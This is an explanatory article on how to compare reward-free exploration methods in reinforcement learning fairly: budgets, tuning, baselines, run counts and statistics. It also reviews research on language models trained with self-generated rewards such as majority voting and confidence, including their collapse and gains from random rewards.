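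Once the task is revealed, an agent can also use reward to choose among skills it learned without reward. *CIC* does this in the first 4,000 of its 100,000 practice steps, trying a range of skills and keeping the one that earns the most. This is a fair use of reward because the steps count towards the practice budget. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, DIAYN tried each of its ten skills for ten episodes in every environment before fine-tuning, but the plotted budget leaves these steps out. With 2,048 environments and up to 256 steps per episode, the omitted steps could total 52 million, about 5% of the longest fine-tuning run. The omission favoured DIAYN, which still did worse than ULEE, the paper's own method.

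To test whether recorded rewards affect exploration, researchers can run the reward-free phase twice with the same random seeds, once with the real rewards and once with random numbers in their place. On hardware that gives repeatable results, the agent should take exactly the same actions both times. Any difference means the rewards are reaching the agent through the program.

An agent can pass this test even if its settings, features, actions or end-of-episode signal contain task information, because these stay the same in both runs. To rule out a particular task's influence, someone who doesn't know the task would have to choose them all before exploration begins.

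## What makes a comparison of reward-free methods fair?

Two exploration methods aren't comparable just because both train without the score. If one uses a better learning algorithm or gets ten times as many frames, it may look like the better explorer whatever its intrinsic reward. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known warning about this in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They noticed that published Atari agents differed in their learning algorithms, training time and tuning, so they reran several exploration bonuses under the same conditions.

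The group trained all its agents with Rainbow, a strong algorithm that estimates the value of each action, for 200 million frames with five random seeds. It tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. There, agents using the 2016 pseudo-count bonus scored about 5,000 points, which matched newer methods such as random network distillation and inverse-dynamics curiosity.

Results on Montezuma's Revenge didn't predict results elsewhere. In five of six other games known to be hard to explore, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy exploration, where the agent usually takes the action it rates best and occasionally a random one. Pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy in every easier game except Seaquest. The fuller version, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), suggests that recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge may come more from architecture changes than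 from better exploration.

Taïga and colleagues used only the bonus from random network distillation and left out other techniques that had been critical to its published scores. Their result is therefore a fair test of the bonus, but not of the complete method.

These agents also received the game score, so only some of the lessons apply to training on intrinsic reward alone. A stronger learning algorithm can still make an old intrinsic reward look like an improvement, and a ranking from one game may still not hold in another. But in easy games, intrinsic rewards did harm largely by distracting agents that were already learning from the score, which can't happen to agents that don't receive it. The success of ε-greedy exploration doesn't carry over either, because an ε-greedy agent has nothing to learn from without a reward.

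### What has to be equal

The learner includes its settings as well as its algorithm. PPO, for example, usually comes with an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of actions random. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) found that random network distillation did poorly when this bonus was switched off. Those agents also learned from the score, but even without it, some of the exploration credited to curiosity may come from the entropy bonus. Both methods in a comparison should have the same entropy bonus, and one run should leave it out.

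Training budgets are easy to misread because an Atari action usually lasts four frames, so 200 million frames are only 50 million decisions. The number of parallel copies of the environment also matters. If the learner updates each time every copy has taken 128 steps, a total budget of 10 million steps allows about 9,800 rounds of updates with 8 copies but only about 610 with 128. Using more copies makes the data in each round more varied, but gives the agent fewer chances to change its behaviour in response. Burda and colleagues designed random network distillation partly because many earlier bonuses were hard to scale to large numbers of copies, so a comparison with few copies could hide one of its main advantages.

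Any reward-free training before the main test should also count toward the training budget. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) compared four intrinsic rewards on MiniGrid. They trained most agents on intrinsic and task reward together, but gave DIAYN a reward-free phase first and subtracted those steps from its total training budget.

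Matching the networks is harder. Two agents can share the same policy network, but disagreement needs several forward models, while random network distillation needs a target and a predictor. These can't be made identical, so the practical solution is to report their sizes and the computing time, and to check whether a larger network helps the simpler method.

The agents also need the same observations. Kayal and colleagues found that count bonuses explored best when agents received a compact description of the grid. When agents received images, the researchers had to group similar images before counting them, and the count bonus did much worse. If they had tested only one type of input, they would have reached a different conclusion about counting.

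Randomness in the game needs care in reward-free training because it can change the reward itself. Taïga and colleagues used *sticky actions*, where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent just chose. This mainly makes the game harder to control for an agent trained on points, but it can also raise the reward of an agent trained on prediction error, because the next screen becomes less predictable.

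Reward normalisation (rescaling rewards to a standard range) causes a similar problem. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that some researchers divide a bonus by its running standard deviation before applying a weight and others don't, so the same published weight can mean different things. If a raw bonus has a standard deviation of 0.001 and the weight is 0.1, the weighted bonus has a standard deviation of 0.0001 without normalisation and 0.1 with it. When the intrinsic reward is the only reward, there is no score to balance it against, but the weight can still affect how stable learning is and how much the entropy bonus counts.

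### Equal settings or equal tuning?

Giving every method identical settings sounds fair, but it favours whichever method those settings happen to suit. Yuan and colleagues show how large the effect can be in RLeXplore, their library of eight intrinsic rewards. Their score-free Mario experiments used the same PPO learner throughout, with five seeds and 10 million steps per run. Starting from settings common in earlier papers, they changed one thing at a time:

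- how they rescaled the images;
- how they rescaled the rewards;
- how much of the agent's experience they used to train the reward's networks;
- how they set those networks' initial weights;
- whether the policy had a memory.

The best settings differed between methods. Six of the eight did best with rescaled rewards. The other two, random network distillation and RE3 (which rewards distance in a fixed random feature space), did best without rescaling. A policy with memory helped only RIDE, which rewards large changes in the agent's features. Inverse-dynamics curiosity needed all of the agent's experience to train its networks, while three of the methods that use a memory of the current episode did best with 10% of it.

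Tuning improved the average result across runs by 66%, and by 86% on a measure that ignores extreme runs. Averaged across the eight rewards, a run with the tuned settings had an 82% chance of beating one with the original settings. Gains this large can change which method scores higher. Suppose an old method scores 0.50 with its usual settings and a new method scores 0.75, so the new one looks 50% better. If tuning raises the old method's score by 86%, it reaches 0.93 and beats the new method.

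Some of the settings may have been chosen by luck. Yuan and colleagues warn that training on only 10% of the data can seriously hurt random network distillation, yet they list 10% as the best setting for that method. They also chose settings one at a time, keeping earlier choices fixed, so they tested only a few of the 72 possible combinations. And because they chose settings by Mario score, their tuned agents still use the score indirectly.

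The better rule is to put equal effort into tuning each method. *JAXenstein* (2026), a set of first-person environments, lists six combinations of settings for random network distillation and six for inverse-dynamics curiosity, so readers can check that both methods got the same number of tries. Mohamed and colleagues compared C-TeC with ETD but tuned only their own method. Keller and colleagues tested 24 intrinsic rewards with the same learner and kept each reward's own scaling, which is a reasonable compromise when a full search would take too much compute.

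Even with equal tuning effort, the choice of games to tune on matters. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an automatic search for an intrinsic reward to use alongside a task reward. The reward it found helped on the training tasks and on one new task, but learning collapsed when the researchers added a reset action that had been absent from the search. Two rewards that looked the same on the tasks used for selection also gave different results on the new one. Only testing on environments that played no part in tuning can reveal such differences.

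Even when every method is well tuned, their ranking may apply to only one kind of environment. Yuan and colleagues made Mario start on a different level in each episode. E3B, which measures novelty within the current episode, did best, and most of the other rewards nearly failed. *ARM-FM* (2025) adapted three rewards from the same library for MiniGrid's DoorKey tasks, where inverse-dynamics curiosity consistently beat random network distillation and disagreement.

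### Two programs with the same name

*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. All used the same settings, and each was trained five times per game with the game score as the reward. Three implementations beat a professional human tester in half their runs, while the other two did so in fewer than 15%.

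Even the three good implementations differed significantly in nine games. One cause was a difference in maximum episode length. In Atlantis, the original implementation averaged 2.09 million points and the other two 0.88 and 0.95 million. After Hundal and colleagues gave the original the same limit as the others, it averaged 0.85 million. This correction removed the significant difference in three of the nine games, and the causes in the other six are still unknown.

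They also repeated three experiments from an earlier study of DDPG, a learning algorithm for continuous control, with a different implementation. Two of the three conclusions changed. For example, the earlier study found that leaving rewards unscaled was clearly best, but in the repeat no scale was better than another.

These agents all learned from task rewards, but an episode limit could matter at least as much for a curious agent. It determines how often the agent returns to familiar places at the start of the game, and so how much novelty it can find. If researchers take one method's results from an old paper and run the other with new code, they can't separate the effect of such differences from that of the intrinsic reward. The safest approach is to run both methods in the same program and change only the reward.

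### Baselines and what they rule out

A random agent shows how much of a result comes from the environment and its controls. It needs an exact description, because holding each random action for 20 frames can take a character much further than choosing a new one every frame. If a method beats the random agent, not just any activity would have produced its result.

Including a do-nothing agent in the comparison shows whether a measure rises regardless of what the agent does. For example, in a game where enemies move and the scenery scrolls, even an agent that never presses a button may have high input entropy. This baseline takes little compute because it requires no training.

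Comparing against an agent trained on a constant reward tests whether the intrinsic reward matters at all. With the end-of-episode signal on, as in the Hopper experiments, this baseline measures how much that signal contributes. Without the signal, the agent has no reason to prefer any action, so its behavior comes only from its initial network, the entropy bonus and noise in training. A stricter baseline would give the agent the curious agent's rewards in shuffled order, which keeps their size and spread but breaks their connection to what the agent did.

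A task-trained agent shows whether the learner could do the task if it had the reward. Researchers often use it to put scores on a common scale:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (reference − random)

If random play scores 100 points, the task-trained agent 1,100 and the curious agent 600, the curious agent's normalised score is 0.5. If the task-trained agent also fails, a low score for the curious agent may mean only that the learner or network is too weak. But the task-trained agent's score isn't always an upper limit. A curious agent can do better on Montezuma's Revenge, which none of the five PPO implementations that Hundal and colleagues tested could solve.

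Human players can show that a game is possible to explore from what appears on the screen. They are most useful for comparison when nobody tells them to get a high score, as in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, although their prior knowledge still gives them an advantage over agents.

### How many runs are enough?

Two runs of the same program can end very differently because the random seed affects the initial network and the agent's early actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, one lucky jump can lead to a key and hundreds of points. Comparisons still commonly use only a few runs. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, compares exploration methods on six Atari games with three runs each.

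*RLDISCOVER* (2026) shows how average scores can mislead. In MountainCar, its agent either reached the goal, scoring about −130, or failed, scoring exactly −200. Three runs happened to include two failures and averaged −178.6. Over ten runs, the same method succeeded eight times and averaged −144.9. Neither average describes a typical run, so the success rate is more informative.

Three runs can also agree by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found two tasks where the uncertainty interval was wider after 20 runs than after three, because the first three had happened to agree.

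A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many runs a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

n = 15.7 × σ²/Δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose the number of rooms an agent finds varies by 4 from run to run. Detecting a difference of 4 rooms takes 16 runs per method, while detecting a difference of 2 takes 63. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same calculation to language models and gets about 99 runs per method for a gain of 2 percentage points, when results vary by 5 points between runs.

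Extra evaluation episodes don't replace extra training runs. If one trained agent plays 200 games, the researcher knows more precisely how good that agent is, but still has only one example of what the training method produces. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the same point about language models tested on 200 questions. Sometimes researchers need more environments instead. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents with and without memory in grid worlds, concludes that claims about new maps need more test maps, not more seeds.

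### The interquartile mean

When scores are averaged over several games, a single very high score can dominate the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the *interquartile mean*, which is the mean of the middle half of the normalised scores, pooled across all runs and games.

Suppose two methods each have two runs on four games, with these eight scores in order:

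| Method | Scores | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 6.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Method A has twice the mean of method B because of one run. The interquartile mean drops that run and puts B ahead. The median would also put B ahead here, but Agarwal and colleagues found that it varies much more than the interquartile mean from one set of runs to another. On 26 Atari games, they needed 50 to 100 runs per game to estimate the median reliably.

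The interquartile mean summarizes typical performance well, but it drops the extreme scores, which can matter in exploration research. Method A's score of 6.5 may be the most interesting result in the experiment if it came from the only agent ever to get past a particular door. The two zeros also matter if they came from agents stuck in the first room. A paper should therefore show all the individual runs beside the interquartile mean.

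The interquartile mean also needs an uncertainty interval, which Agarwal and colleagues compute with a *stratified bootstrap*. For each game, the bootstrap randomly draws as many runs as there were originally, allowing repeats, so five runs might become runs 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5. It then recalculates the interquartile mean, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. This worked well with ten runs per game, but with three the intervals were too narrow. If two methods' intervals overlap, an interval for the difference between them is a better check of whether the methods differ.

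A comparison must also score every method's runs in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues found that switching from final scores to the highest score during training could change results by more than the real gap between algorithms.

### What a paper should disclose

| Disclosure | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Every part of the learning signal, including the entropy bonus and end-of-episode signal | The agent trained without extrinsic reward |
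| The code, learner and episode limit used for every method | The difference comes from the intrinsic reward, not the program |
| Frames, parallel copies, number of updates and any earlier training | One method explores more with the same experience |
| Network sizes and computing time | The gain doesn't come from a larger model |
| Settings tried for each method, and the games and measure used to choose them | Every method had the same chance to do well |
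| Observations, random elements and normalisation | Others can reproduce the same reward under the same conditions |
| Results for random, do-nothing and constant-reward agents | The behaviour comes from the intrinsic reward |
| Results for a task-trained agent and, where possible, people | The result is good in absolute terms, not just better than a weak rival |
| All individual runs, with an interval for the difference between methods | The ranking would probably hold in new runs |
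| Results in environments not used for tuning | The method works beyond the games it was developed on |

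## What happens when language models are trained on their own rewards?

Training language models without an outside reward raises the same problems with baselines and hidden task information, plus a few new ones. Reinforcement learning is a common way to improve these models, especially at mathematics. The state is the question plus the text written so far, an action is the next *token* (a word or part of one), and an episode is one complete answer. Usually the model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives a reward of 1 to each answer whose final result matches a reference solution. Reference solutions become harder to supply as models approach expert level, so several research groups have tried rewards that the model computes from its own answers.

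### Agreement and confidence

*You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) describes two of these methods. In one, TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), the model answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. If five of eight answers are 12, two are 15 and one is 9, the five get 1 and the other three get 0. The usual learning algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each 12 a score of +0.77 and each of the others −1.29. The model becomes more likely to answer 12, although nobody has checked whether 12 is right.

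The other method, Intuitor, rewards confidence. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and Intuitor measures confidence by how far these probabilities are from equal. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several similar rewards. One is higher when the entropy of the token probabilities is lower, and another is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer.

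The rewards a language model gives itself favour what it already finds likely, whereas curiosity rewards an agent when its predictions fail. These self-generated rewards are closer to the reward for familiar states that taught an agent to play Tetris. The model also learns nothing from the outside world. An agent gets new observations by exploring its environment, but a model that takes a vote among its own answers only gets more of its own output.

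The training is reward-free in that the learning signal never uses correct answers. However, every prompt states the task, and people chose the questions and wrote the rule for extracting the final answer.

### How voting sharpens a preference

He and colleagues analyse training that maximises the reward but penalises the model for moving away from its current behaviour, with a weight β on the penalty. The best solution multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the most common answer has probability p, its new probability is

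p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.6 and β = 1, the first round of training raises the rewarded answer's probability to 1.63/(1.63 + 0.4), or about 0.80. A second round raises it to 0.92 and a third to 0.97. Each round multiplies the answer's odds by e, whether or not the answer is right. If the rewarded answer is wrong and the correct answer started with the remaining 0.4, the correct answer's probability drops to 0.20 after one round and 0.08 after two.

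Real training moves only part of the way in each round. He et al. proved that it still converges on the answer that was most common at the start, as long as that answer stays in the lead and every update makes some progress. They checked this on four problems, sampling 1,024 answers per update. The leading answers started with only 7% to 15% of the votes and had at least 98.5% after 50 updates, so a "majority" answer can begin as one that the model rarely gives.

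### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. They rewarded it for agreeing with the majority of eight answers, then tested it on competition problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. At first it did at least as well as a model trained on the correct answers. Later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, so someone who tracked only the reward would have thought training was going well.

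Better settings only delayed the collapse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data. Sampling more answers per question made the model collapse sooner. With eight answers it stayed stable for a full pass, but with 16 it collapsed within 220 updates, and with 32 within 180. A vote over more answers is more reliable, but it also pushes the model harder towards the winning answer.

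A confidence reward based on the product of token probabilities favours short answers, because ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, while a hundred give 0.00003. Confidence rewards based on average entropy favour repetition, since the model can easily predict a phrase it has just written. Intuitor's reward and the majority vote degraded most slowly.

To see whether training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. Training changed whether the model's top answer was correct on only three of the 25. But it could help on other problems. In a separate test with six problems on which the model's most confident answer was mostly wrong, training on any one of them corrected the model's answers to two problems it hadn't trained on.

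### Small sets of questions

Whether the model collapsed depended on the number of training questions. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k for 600 updates, using 32 questions per update. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions and collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and for 512 questions held across all three random seeds. Repetition can't have caused the collapse, because the model saw each question 600 times in the smallest set and only about 37 times in the set of 512.

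This makes *test-time training* more practical. The model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the solutions, and these question sets are often small. On the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then stayed level, and it also improved on AIME 2024. In a harsher test, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 questions chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong, and accuracy on both competition sets still improved. This eases the concern about collapse, but it also means that the improvement didn't come from correct information in the votes.

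### Why more questions can cause collapse

The sharpening formula treats each question separately, so it can't explain why the number of questions matters. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that questions affect one another through shared parameters. In the simplest version, every question has two possible answers, + and −, and the log-odds of answering + to question i are

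zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ is specific to question i, v is shared by all the questions, and λ is the coupling strength. v could represent a habit, such as preferring short answers or a particular number. With N questions, each uᵢ gets 1/N of the training signal, while v gets a contribution from every question.

If half the questions lean towards + and half towards −, their pushes on v cancel out. Suppose chance then moves v slightly towards +. With three sampled answers per question, an undecided question pushes harder the more it leans. The questions leaning towards + now push harder, those leaning towards − push less, and v moves further towards +. This feedback stops once the model gives each question's favoured answer a probability above about 79%. With more questions, each one takes longer to get there, and the shared drift has more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number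 of questions:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the chance imbalance and G is larger when the model starts out less certain.

Ding simulated this with λ = 0.1. Each favoured answer started with a probability of 62%, and 80% of these answers were correct. The critical number of questions was about 536. With many more questions than that, the reward went to 1 and accuracy fell to 50%, because the model gave every question the same answer. The critical number fell from 5,750 to 60 as Ding increased λ from 0.035 to 0.28, and nobody has measured λ in a pretrained language model, so the similarity between 536 and the 512 questions in He and colleagues' experiment means little.

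Ding also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to judge whether three digits add up to more than three others. A version in which no parameter could shift all the answers in the same direction never collapsed. Collapse returned when such a parameter was put back, which is good evidence for the mechanism in this network. But forecasts of collapse based on the network before self-rewarded training were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

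When the transformer received a bonus for using + and − equally often, it no longer gave one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed some other pattern unrelated to the task.

### Using collapse as a forecast

He et al. suggest using the timing of the collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training on correct answers. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the update at which fewer than 1% of the self-assigned rewards match those that the correct answers would give. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training. Finding the collapse step for all seven took 1.19 billion tokens, while ordinary training took 6.66 billion, about 5.6 times as many.

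With settings chosen to speed up collapse, three models collapsed by update 22 and the other four lasted at least 112 updates. A measure that separates these two groups may still rank the models within each group poorly. He et al. also write that the method needs no correct answers. This is true of the training, but their measure needs labels because its definition compares rewards with those for correct answers. A version without labels would have to track something else, such as how often the model gives the same answer to different questions.

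He and colleagues see more promise in rewards from checking, because many solutions are easier to check than to find. They had models judge their own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and this worked much better than a confidence reward. An instruction-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B rose from just above 60% to over 80%, but the base version learned with only one of the two checking prompts they tried. They count checking as an external kind of reward, although here the model itself was the judge, which made the check less independent than one done by a calculator.

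### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that an early rise in accuracy does not necessarily mean that agreement or confidence carries useful information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on the MATH-500 test, with five different rewards.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
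| The majority answer | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Training on majority-vote rewards produced a gain of 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than training on rewards assigned by coin toss. Without the coin-toss run, the whole gain would have seemed to come from voting. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly improved little or got worse with random rewards.

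Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. They attribute this increase to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability. A limit of 20%, for example, stops a token with a probability of 0.05 from rising above 0.06, but doesn't restrict the rise of a token at 0.9, because a 20% increase would take it past 1. Training can therefore reinforce behavior that is already likely, even when the rewards are random. Without clipping, runs improved or got worse by chance.

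*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation and points instead to the model's strength, since a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. *Probe with Participation Trophies* tested whether having fewer wrong answers is enough. It trained an earlier and a later checkpoint from OLMo-2's original training on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. On answers written by the later checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Something about the model being trained must therefore matter as well as the quality of the answers.

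The same study replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs with random rewards. When the instruction was random too, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The rewards contained no information about correctness, so the model must have used the information about the task in the instruction.

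Rewarding confidence and rewarding uncertainty can give similar gains. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang examines a case in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 27.4 points on MATH-500 from training that only encouraged it to be less certain. A gain from rewarding confidence is therefore weak evidence that confidence was the right thing to reward.

A constant reward is a useful control for game-playing agents, but it doesn't work for language models trained with GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, so equal rewards all become zero and the model learns nothing. Shuffling the majority-vote rewards within each group would be a better control.

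### Weak baselines and familiar tests

Some of the reported gains may come from testing the original model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers, three of them on confidence rewards. Most reported a starting score well below the official or standardised one, and in quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the original model had in those official or standardised tests. Prompting can also make a large difference. Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 49.4% to 64.4% without training by making it begin its answers by saying it would use Python. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a gain of 19.4 points from a deliberately "spurious" prompt.

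But Chandak and colleagues took their baselines from other evaluations instead of testing each model the same way before and after training. A better test might raise both scores and leave the gain unchanged. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) ran its own comparison and found that Qwen's official chat format sharply lowered the base model's score. Much of the apparent gain came from the model learning to use that format, although random rewards still helped.

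The model may also have seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in the newer Qwen3-8B.

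Memorisation isn't the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* used newly generated arithmetic problems, and one OLMo-2 checkpoint still gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards over eight runs, though four of the runs accounted for most of the gain. Across twelve checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, so a result from a single checkpoint is weak evidence about the method.

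These doubts affect the best evidence that voting does more than sharpen. After TTRL on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right 68.1% of the time. Majority voting over 1,024 answers from the original model scored only 50.8%. Training could not have beaten that score if it had only reinforced the original model's most common answers. The difference is about five problems, so on some of them the most common answer must have changed from wrong to right, which the convergence theorem assumes doesn't happen. He and colleagues conclude that the model became more capable. But Shao and colleagues raised the same model's AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points with random rewards, and TTRL's comparison did not include a random-reward run.

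### Who decides when to stop?

Because self-rewarded models tend to improve and then collapse, the choice of checkpoint can decide the result. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) found that all its unsupervised methods eventually collapsed, so it stopped each successful run at its highest validation accuracy and tested that checkpoint. Calculating validation accuracy requires correct answers, so the researchers used labels to decide when to stop, even though the labels never entered the reward. A game score can guide the tuning of a curious agent in much the same way. On two Qwen models, one of these methods beat training on correct answers, but because it used labelled validation data, the result doesn't show how well the method would work without any labels.

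*PragReST* (2026), a study of how models interpret implied meaning, chooses the checkpoint by a fixed rule, using new questions generated by the model and a judge based on the original model. None of these questions appear in the final tests, so the test answers can't influence the choice. However, the judge may share the trained model's mistakes, so the rule could select a checkpoint that has become confidently wrong.
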